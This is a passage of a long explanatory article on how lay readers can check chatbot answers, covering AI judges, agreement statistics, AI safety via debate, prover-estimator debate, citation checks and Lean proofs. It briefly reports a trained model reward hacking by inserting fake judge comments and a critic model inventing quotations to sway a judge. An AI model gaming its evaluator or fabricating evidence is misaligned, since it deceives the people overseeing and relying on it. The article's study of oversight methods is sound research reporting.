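| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 91% | 89% | 1.02 | 13% |
| o3, simple question | 78% | 45% | 1.8 | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 3.0 | 31% |
| Two models, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 4.5 | 40% |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prompted with a simple question, it judged answers about as well as a reader who approves 90 percent of them whether or not they are correct. The strict validators were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but most of what they accepted was still wrong because so few answers were right to begin with. If correct answers to the unsolved questions were also three times as likely to pass as wrong ones, finding 10 correct out of 91 would mean that about 4 percent were correct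 before validation. Today's stronger models would probably get a higher share right before validation.

OpenAI's o3 judged answers with 65 percent accuracy but answered only 20 percent of the questions correctly. Nie and colleagues cite these figures to argue that judging is easier than answering, but the figures do not establish that, because at least 80 percent of the answers were wrong and a judge that rejected everything would have scored higher than o3. The likelihood ratios are better evidence that the validators had some skill, though they do not show whether that skill extended to questions the validators could not answer themselves.

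A reader who wants a second opinion does better to ask another model the original question, without showing it the first answer, and then compare the two answers. If the second model cannot answer the question, its answer may well differ from the first, which at least gives the reader a warning. A model shown only the first answer, without a counterargument, may simply approve it.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

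Someone with many verdicts from several models might hope to calculate how accurate the models are without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published a statistical method for doing this with human raters in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for medical tests in 1980.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains the Hui-Walter method, which needs two tests and two populations. For chatbots, the tests could be two AI judges and the populations could be answers on two topics. Suppose the judges accept correct answers at rates a₁ and a₂ and incorrect ones at rates b₁ and b₂, and that the base rate on a topic is θ. Then:

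P(both accept) = a₁a₂θ + b₁b₂(1 − θ)

Similar equations give the chance that only the first judge accepts an answer and the chance that only the second does. With two topics, there are six equations and six unknowns (the four acceptance rates and a base rate for each topic), so it is possible to solve for all the unknowns.

The method works only if the share of correct answers differs between the topics and each judge accepts correct answers at the same rate in both topics, and likewise incorrect ones. The judges' errors must also be independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The method also requires assuming that the judges are better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout would fit the data equally well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same assumption when it estimates error rates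 from one model's repeated verdicts.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose two equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions and agree on 68 percent of them. If their errors are independent and they are better than chance, each must be right 80 percent of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But lower accuracy with correlated errors produces exactly the same agreement:

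| Accuracy of each model | Correlation between errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 68% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 68% |

The two models in the last row do no better than a coin flip, and their correlation is slightly lower than the one Kohli measured.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if nothing is known about how the models' errors depend on each other, any pattern of verdicts is compatible with any base rate of correct answers from 0 to 100 percent. This is because the models might produce the same pattern of verdicts for correct and incorrect answers. The verdicts would then give no information about the base rate, just as with a single reader who approves both equally often. Assuming that the models accept correct answers at least as often as incorrect ones doesn't help, because the two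 rates could still be equal.

Medical researchers face the same problem when two tests measure the same substance in the blood. In a simulation, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased estimates of accuracy, though this was still much better than treating one imperfect test as always right. Researchers can allow for dependence, but according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, they need to know which tests depend on each other. For chatbots, that would mean knowing which errors two models are likely to share.

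Combining the models' votes in better ways helps only a little. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method and a vote weighted by each model's accuracy. Even when Kohli used the known answers to set the weights, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

A little outside information can help a lot. Suppose a panel accepts 70 percent of a chatbot's answers, and earlier tests have shown that it accepts at least 90 percent of correct answers and rejects at least 80 percent of incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues' formulas then imply that between about 63 percent ((0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8) and 78 percent (0.7/0.9) of the chatbot's answers are correct, however the models' errors are related. But those tests require questions with known answers, and the new questions must be similar enough to them for the panel's acceptance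 rates to carry over.

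## Hearing the case against an answer

Several chatbots can agree on a wrong answer because they all make the same mistake. A person can instead have two capable systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than either. Each side wins by showing that the other is wrong, so each has a reason to find errors and explain them in terms the judge can follow. Deciding whether one objection holds may be easier than judging the whole answer.

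Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for the people supervising them. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

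The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give theoretical reasons to believe this, but say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit, and error 4 in the flawed explanation depends on that count. According to the sample, the estimated number of primes up to x is off by at most about log x.

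Suppose Alice defends this claim in a debate and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses x = 1,000,000, where log x is about 13.8. The estimate there is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130. Alice replies that the count is 78,620, which would make the error 8. A judge who cannot count the primes has no way to tell which count is right.

Alice must now state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 78,620. That total is 122 too high, so her figure for at least one half is also too high. Bob can count primes, so he picks a half where Alice's figure is too high, and she has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, only one number is left.

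| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 78,620 | 78,498 |
| 1 to 500,000 | 41,538 | 41,538 |
| 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 37,082 | 36,960 |
| 611,161 only | 1 | 0 |

Alice must now claim that 611,161 is prime. Bob answers that it equals 613 × 997, which the judge can check by multiplying. The judge has only added pairs of numbers and multiplied once, and doesn't need to know what the zeta function is. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have found no false half to attack, so Alice does best by telling the truth.

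If Alice argues that "about log x" allows an error of 130, Bob can choose a trillion, where the error is far larger, and about 40 halvings will settle the count. Refuting the sample's claim doesn't establish the correct bound, because no single count can confirm that the error stays within some multiple of √x·log x for every x.

Irving and colleagues also draw an analogy between debate and complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with limited computing time who checks one proposed solution can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most researchers believe is much larger. But this result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

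### Experiments with non-experts and weaker models

To test such a method, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the non-experts supervise the model using the method under test. The experts stay out of the process and provide the standard for marking the results. The closer the non-experts come to what experts would have achieved, the better the method works.

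Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Participants without expertise chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model defended opposite statements in three turns each of up to 100 words.

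Another group heard from a single copy, which defended either the true or the false statement and answered the participant's questions. Researchers call this consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as these participants.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
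| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy by more than chance would easily explain (p = .028). However, the debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The group appears from the percentages to have had 92 members, too few to show clearly that its final accuracy of 57.6 percent was better than guessing or than the other group's 48.8 percent.

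If the two statements are equally likely to be true beforehand, 57.6 percent accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.36, close to the 1.44 for the exam participants who read arguments for and against an answer.

People's confidence after reading a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled two groups that had read debates and found that 61.3 percent of the groups' verdicts were correct. People held 28 percent of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75 percent of those were correct.

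*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found a similar contrast. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results of the AI judges in the table. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, and could see the whole problem. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In the other, a critic also gave its view of whether the answer was correct, and why.

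In three of the five pairs of models, the critic lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what it says. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the need to check the critic is a serious problem for lay readers, who often cannot do so.

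The best recent evidence on mathematics comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. This resembles training on human approval, but with an AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

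When the researchers also trained a critic to attack the solutions, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when known answers determined the reward. The gain from the critic is small, but without it, accuracy also fell after its peak, and a developer who had no known answers would not have noticed the fall.

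### Was the judge missing a text or a skill?

Earlier experiments reported much larger gains. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

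These judges hadn't seen the text, but they could understand the right sentence as well as anyone once a debater quoted it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which found that debate worked better than consultancy, also hid the text from its judges. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge likewise saw only part of the evidence. It was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when competing debaters chose which six pixels it saw.

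A quotation about complex numbers may not help someone who doesn't know what a complex number is. Debate helps less when the judge can see all the material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on several kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

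Debate still tended to beat consultancy in that study, but consultancy is a low standard when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher noted that the AI judge in one earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge would be right on only about half the questions, however good the consultant was.

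Some mistakes in the flawed explanation are easier to check than others. A quotation from a reliable reference work or news report would settle the height of the first zero and the status of the hypothesis. The definition and the size of the error in the prime count are harder to check, because the reader also has to understand why the quoted formula contradicts the explanation.

A search engine lets people check a claim without hearing a debate. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing them explanations for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they were not significantly more accurate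 than people using a search engine. People given both search results and a model's explanation did no better than those given search results alone. The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones can search the web and quote what they find, so the results might be different today.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob, the honest debater, can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when they organised debates between people about physics problems, a debater defending a wrong answer could often construct a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

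Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A standard test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this can choose some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the unknown factors. Splitting the claims again doesn't help, because the same problem recurs at every step. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong without saying which, and the two complaints look the same to the judge.

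Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, someone who checks 50 steps has a 5 percent chance of finding it. Otherwise, they find 50 correct steps, as they would in a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found it harder to tell the honest physics arguments from the dishonest ones. The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 separate claims before the debaters had worked through half of them, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to reach the right verdict.

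The flawed explanation of the Riemann hypothesis makes only about fourteen claims, and a mathematician would find the false ones quickly, so it is not an obfuscated argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for a long derivation or a large program is more likely to encounter one.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side does not have to locate the flaw:

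1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the RSA example, the estimator can give both claims low probabilities without knowing the factors. The prover would have to show that one of these probabilities is too low, but doesn't know the factors either. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins and the judge does not accept the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover.

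However, some correct arguments also lose. The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims do not change its conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 percent. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them hold is about 37 percent. To win, the prover would have to show that the 99 percent estimates should have been 100 percent. Long mathematical proofs often depend on every step in this way.

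According to the July 2026 revision of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in the theory's main theorem, caused by the way the preprint defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and later joined as co-authors.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the method on questions about long passages, using two small language models with about a billion parameters each. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size was not the only cause, but models of that size are far weaker than current chatbots. The experiment shows that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour despite a mathematical guarantee, but it is weak evidence about stronger models.

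### Asking a chatbot for the strongest objection

A lay reader can use part of this approach without organising a debate. In a new conversation, preferably with a different chatbot, the reader can paste in the answer and ask for the strongest objection to it, then ask for the single claim that the objection most depends on, stated so that a non-expert could look it up or calculate it. A long exchange is probably unnecessary. In the three successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

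For error 4, a good reply would be that the estimate for the number of primes up to a million is 130 too high, although log x is only about 13.8. The reader can check this by finding the true count in a table of primes and getting the estimate from a calculator for the function Li(x). If the reply is only a general complaint, such as that the explanation "oversimplifies the error term", the reader has nothing to check and should ask again. The second chatbot may also share the first one's mistake, so its failure to object to a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

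An objection can also be invented. A chatbot asked for objections will usually supply some, even when the answer is correct. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic facing a weakened judge made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Given a corrected version of the Riemann explanation, a chatbot might wrongly object that the first zero is at 21.02, not 14.13, which would sound to a newcomer like an expert's correction.

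The more accurate a chatbot's answers are, the more often a convincing objection to one of them will be mistaken. Suppose a reader rejects an answer whenever an objection sounds convincing, and so rejects 60 percent of incorrect answers and 40 percent of correct ones. If 70 percent of the chatbot's answers are correct, 61 percent of the rejected answers will be correct. If 95 percent of its answers are correct, 93 percent of the rejected answers will be correct.

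The reader should check the claim an objection depends on before changing their mind about the answer. Looking up the first zero would show that 14.13 was right and the objection was wrong.

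## Checking an answer claim by claim with sources and calculations

Looking up one number settles a dispute about the first zero, and a reader can check a whole answer in the same piecemeal way:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Sort the claims by what would settle each one, such as a definition, a calculation, a published table or recent news.
3. Check the claims within reach.
4. Record the others as unchecked, and note what would settle them.

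This produces a list of claims marked true, false or unchecked, which tells other people far more than "clear and accurate".

### Splitting the answer and recording the results

*EJAI* (2026), a paper about an AI system for questions on data centres and environmental justice, gives rules for the first step, splitting the answer into claims. Each claim should make sense on its own, with names instead of pronouns and every number kept exact. A sentence that states several independent facts becomes several claims, and interpretive statements go on a separate list.

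Under these rules, one sentence of the flawed explanation becomes "The first zero of the Riemann zeta function above the horizontal axis is at a height of about 21.02." The remark that the zeros are "the most important inputs" is an interpretation, so it isn't one of the fourteen claims.

A claim is easily lost when an answer is split into claims. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that checks the claims in AI-written legal answers. Two people with legal training judged 148 claims, and the tool had flagged 87.5 percent of the ones they questioned. But they worked from the tool's own list, so they could not notice claims it had left out. The rules in *EJAI* guard against such omissions by requiring an entry for every sentence of the answer, even one with no claims.

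In the last step, a reader needs to distinguish unchecked claims from false ones. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, gives each claim two labels. One shows whether the material the agent consulted supports the claim, and the other shows whether the claim is verified, refuted or unverified. A claim can therefore be true even if that material doesn't support it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a useful habit for auditors who cannot settle a claim, which is to mark it "undecidable" and name the record they would have needed. The paper also notes that some claims, such as "our agent is safe", are too vague to check with any records.

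### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a chatbot gives 613 × 997 as the factorisation of 611,161, the number at the end of Alice and Bob's debate. Finding a factor by trying the primes in order would take 112 divisions, because 613 is the 112th prime, but checking the chatbot's answer takes only one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess.

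Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. A false general claim often has a short certificate too, because a single exception refutes it. For example, the zero at −2 refutes the claim that all the zeros have real part 1/2. A true claim about infinitely many zeros is harder to check because examples can't confirm it. Confirming it requires a proof, which most readers can't follow, although a computer can check one written in Lean.

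Most technical prose doesn't include a proof that a non-expert can check. For example, when a chatbot writes that the zeros "determine how large its error can be", there is no calculation for the reader to repeat. An expert can judge the claim at once from what they already know, but a newcomer would have to learn some of the subject first or find a source they trust.

### Checking the flawed explanation

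A reader can find errors 1 and 2 by comparing the sample's conditions word by word with a textbook definition, without understanding all of it. The sample gives the series "for every such s", while a textbook gives it only where the real part of s is above 1. The sample has "all of its zeros" where a textbook has "all nontrivial zeros". A difference in wording might be harmless, so the reader still has to check whether any case fits one version but not the other. For error 2, the textbook's list of trivial zeros shows that such cases exist.

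Software settles the height of the first zero. The free library mpmath, for the programming language Python, numbers the nontrivial zeros upwards from the horizontal axis:

```
from mpmath import zetazero, zeta
print(zetazero(1))
print(zeta(-2))
```

The first result is about 0.5 + 14.1347i, so the sample's 21.02 is wrong. The second is 0, which confirms the exception to the claim about all zeros.

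Putting 1/2 + 21.022i into the zeta function gives a value very close to 0, but this shows only that there is a zero near that height, not that it is the first one, as the sample claims. A reader who asks a chatbot to write code to find the first zero should run it themselves and make sure that it computes zero number 1, since the chatbot might write code that seems to confirm a wrong height.

The reader can check error 4 against published tables. At x = 10^12 (a trillion), OEIS's *A057754* gives the logarithmic-integral estimate as 37,607,950,281. The true number of primes is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is 38,263 too high, and OEIS's *A057752* lists the same difference. That is far more than the sample's "at most about log x" allows, since the natural logarithm of a trillion is about 27.6. It is well within the correct bound, √x·log x, which is about 27.6 million.

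Another table, OEIS's *A106313*, gives 38,262. Its integral starts at 2 instead of 0, which lowers the estimate by about 1.05. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, but a reader who finds two different figures should check whether the sources define the quantity the same way before deciding that one is wrong.

The choice of x matters more. A careful reader might start with small numbers that they can count by hand, and these appear to support the sample:

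| x | Error in the estimate | log x | √x·log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 130 | 13.8 | 13,816 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 38,263 | 27.6 | 27,631,021 |

Larger values can mislead a reader too. By Littlewood's theorem, the estimate is too low infinitely often, but it is too high in all 29 entries of OEIS's table of differences, which runs from x = 10 to x = 10^29. Someone who saw only the table could reasonably conclude that the estimate is always too high. The figure at a trillion therefore refutes the sample's bound but does not establish the correct one, so the reader has to rely on a textbook for that.

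To catch error 5, the reader needs to run a new search and check the dates on the results. A search in December 2026 finds the certification of 21 November, along with many older pages that describe the hypothesis as open. The reader should follow the newest reliable result and write down the date of the search.

### A claim out of reach

Suppose the chatbot had also explained why the proof works: "It compares an upper and a lower bound on one quantity, and the comparison leaves no room for a zero off the line." The reader may find a published outline of the proof with similar phrases, but they would have to understand the outline to judge whether the chatbot's sentence is a fair summary. The certification doesn't help, because it covers the theorem and its formal proof, not English descriptions of them. Even mathematicians were still working to understand the proof in late November 2026.

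The reader should therefore record this claim as "unchecked: needs a number theorist who has studied the proof". It would be a mistake to mark it true because the other claims about the proof were true, or false because the explanation had five errors elsewhere. With the extra claim, the complete record looks like this:

| Claims | What the reader used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What a prime is; primes become rarer; the estimate is excellent | Arithmetic and tables of prime counts | 3 true |
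| Riemann's 1859 result; the inputs are complex numbers; the zeros control the error | Textbook | 3 true |
| The series works for every s; all zeros have real part 1/2 | Textbook | 2 false |
| The first zero is at 21.02 | Software | 1 false |
| The error stays near log x | Published tables | 1 false |
| Computers have checked 12 trillion zeros; the prize dates from 2000 | Search | 2 true |
| The hypothesis is unproved | Dated search | 1 false |
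| No simple pattern predicts the next prime; why the proof works | Nothing within reach | 2 unchecked |

Eight of the fifteen claims are true, five are false and two are unchecked. The explanation's accuracy is therefore between 53 percent (8/15) and 67 percent (10/15). A written record of these results, including the two questions for a mathematician, would be useful to a friend.

### How far sources can take a non-expert

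The sample's errors are unusually easy to settle. GPQA, a 2023 set of exam questions, shows how poorly searching can work on harder subjects. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry and tried to make them "Google-proof". Highly skilled people from other fields averaged over 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and got 34 percent right. Experts in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting questions where they later recognised a flaw.

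Guessing alone would give a score of 25 percent. Someone who finds the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34 percent then corresponds to finding the answer to only 12 percent of the questions, and 65 percent corresponds to 53 percent. The question writers tried to write questions that a web search wouldn't answer, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary questions. The participants also had to find an answer, which can be harder than checking one. Still, the result shows that intelligent people with time and a search engine sometimes do much worse than people who know the subject.

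Reading a source also helps less than one might expect, even when the reader doesn't have to find it. In the experiment with the invented assistant Theta, Kim and colleagues gave people links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still agreed with the assistant 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who didn't. When Theta was right, the figures were 82 and 75 percent. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 after opening a link and about 1 without opening one. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may arise because more careful people click more.

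### Three questions about a citation

Chatbots often cite sources, which saves the reader a search. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation in a health answer: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. For a technical explanation, the third question becomes whether the source is correct.

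**Does the source exist?** Early chatbots often invented references. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access gave working links only 40 to 70 percent of the time. Newer models do better but still make some references up. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 without search, requesting 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers. The study matched 78.3 percent of the references to a real publication at low reasoning effort and 84.8 percent at high effort. Some of the others may also exist, since a database can be incomplete and a reference to a real paper can have a slightly wrong title.

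Agreement between models is good evidence that a citation is accurate, because two models that invent a title will rarely invent the same one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases. When at least three models cited the same work, the citation was accurate 95.6 percent of the time.

A mention in someone else's reference list is weak evidence that a work exists, so it is safer to look for the work itself. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers. Some references matched no database even before language models became common, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimated that the collections they studied contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone. They also tracked a group of biology preprints that were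 later published in journals, and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

A cited page may be real and on the right topic but not contain the claim. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers with SourceCheckup, a program that splits each response into statements and compares them with the cited sources. They found that between 50 and 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

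Later tests of newer models are no more reassuring. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make 150 tool calls, such as searches, instead of 2, its share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent, though the links still worked.

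Onweller and colleagues call this measure "factual accuracy", which is misleading because even a true claim failed if the cited page didn't mention it. Their program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so it may have checked some claims against pages that weren't cited to support them.

A claim may also lack support only because its citation is faulty. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up medical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims this way. When an AI judge searched the sections the model had read, it found enough evidence to raise the figure to 85.1 percent. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some attached to correct answers.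 A bad citation is therefore a reason to mark a claim unchecked and look for another source.

An exact quotation makes it much easier for a non-expert to check a claim against its source. The reader can search the page for the quoted words, then read the sentences around them for a condition such as "where the real part of s is above 1".

**Is it right?** A source can support a claim and still be wrong. Anyone who checked the sample's definition against the August article in *Scientific American* would have found the same simplification and marked the claim true. The older pages that call the hypothesis unproved would also have supported error 5. A definition needs a source that gives the exact conditions, and a claim about the present needs a recent one.

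Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared whether cited pages supported an answer's statements with whether those statements were accurate. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the statements that cited them, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. An earlier study of simpler, non-medical questions found only 11 percent of claims unsupported, so the rate varies widely with the questions and the method of judging.

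They then scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others (the correlation was 0.01). This comparison was between whole overviews, so a supported statement could still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89 percent were for leaving something out, which good citations for the statements they did include could not have prevented.

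Checking each claim in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Even specialists can overlook kinds of error that they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers, and a list of 20 error types then seemed to help them find invented details and faulty citations that they had missed. Only ten scientists took part in that stage, but the method takes a lay reader little effort. They can go through a textbook's treatment of the topic and check whether the chatbot's answer includes each condition or exception.

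### Which claims to check

The claims that are easiest to check may also be the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right. A date or definition that appears on thousands of web pages is quick to look up, and it probably appeared many times in the chatbot's training data. The reader of the flawed explanation might confirm the list of primes, the year of Riemann's paper and the Clay prize in five minutes. All three are correct, so a reader who checked only those would miss all five of the explanation's errors.

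Agnoli and colleagues found that about 6 percent of the AI Overviews on low-risk health questions cited no sources, compared with 18 percent of those on high-risk questions. Someone who checks only the answers with links will therefore miss a larger share of the high-risk ones.

One remedy is to choose claims at random before finding out how hard they are to check. If five of fourteen claims are false, three random checks have a 77 percent chance of including at least one of them, and five checks have a 94 percent chance. If only one claim is false, three checks have just a 21 percent chance of including it, so passing a few checks is weak evidence that an answer has no errors. If the reader can't check a chosen claim, they should record it as unchecked, because replacing it with an easier one would bring back the bias that random choice was meant to remove.

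A reader who plans to act on the answer should also check whatever the decision depends on, however long that takes. For a programmer who wants to use the error bound in a calculation, error 4 matters more than the other four together.

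## What a computer-checked proof settles, and what it leaves to the reader

Anyone who checks an explanation by hand has to leave some claims unchecked. With a mathematical proof written in Lean, a computer can check every step, and the people who rely on the result don't have to follow any of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 has about 17 million lines. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and released the Lean files without a paper to explain them. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's library of checked mathematics.)

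### How a small program checks a long proof

A small program called the kernel checks a finished Lean proof and accepts or rejects it, whoever or whatever wrote it. For example, Lean defines a number n as even if there is some r for which n = r + r, so a proof that 2 is even has to supply an r and show that it works. The kernel accepts the proof if r is 1, because 1 + 1 is 2, and rejects it if r is 3, because 3 + 3 is 6. In a longer proof, most steps apply an earlier theorem, and the kernel checks that the proof meets that theorem's conditions. This check doesn't depend on why the author took the step.

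An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and most of Mathlib rests on three standard ones. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can add more axioms, including the theorem itself, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

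Writing proofs in this much detail used to take years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, at roughly 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

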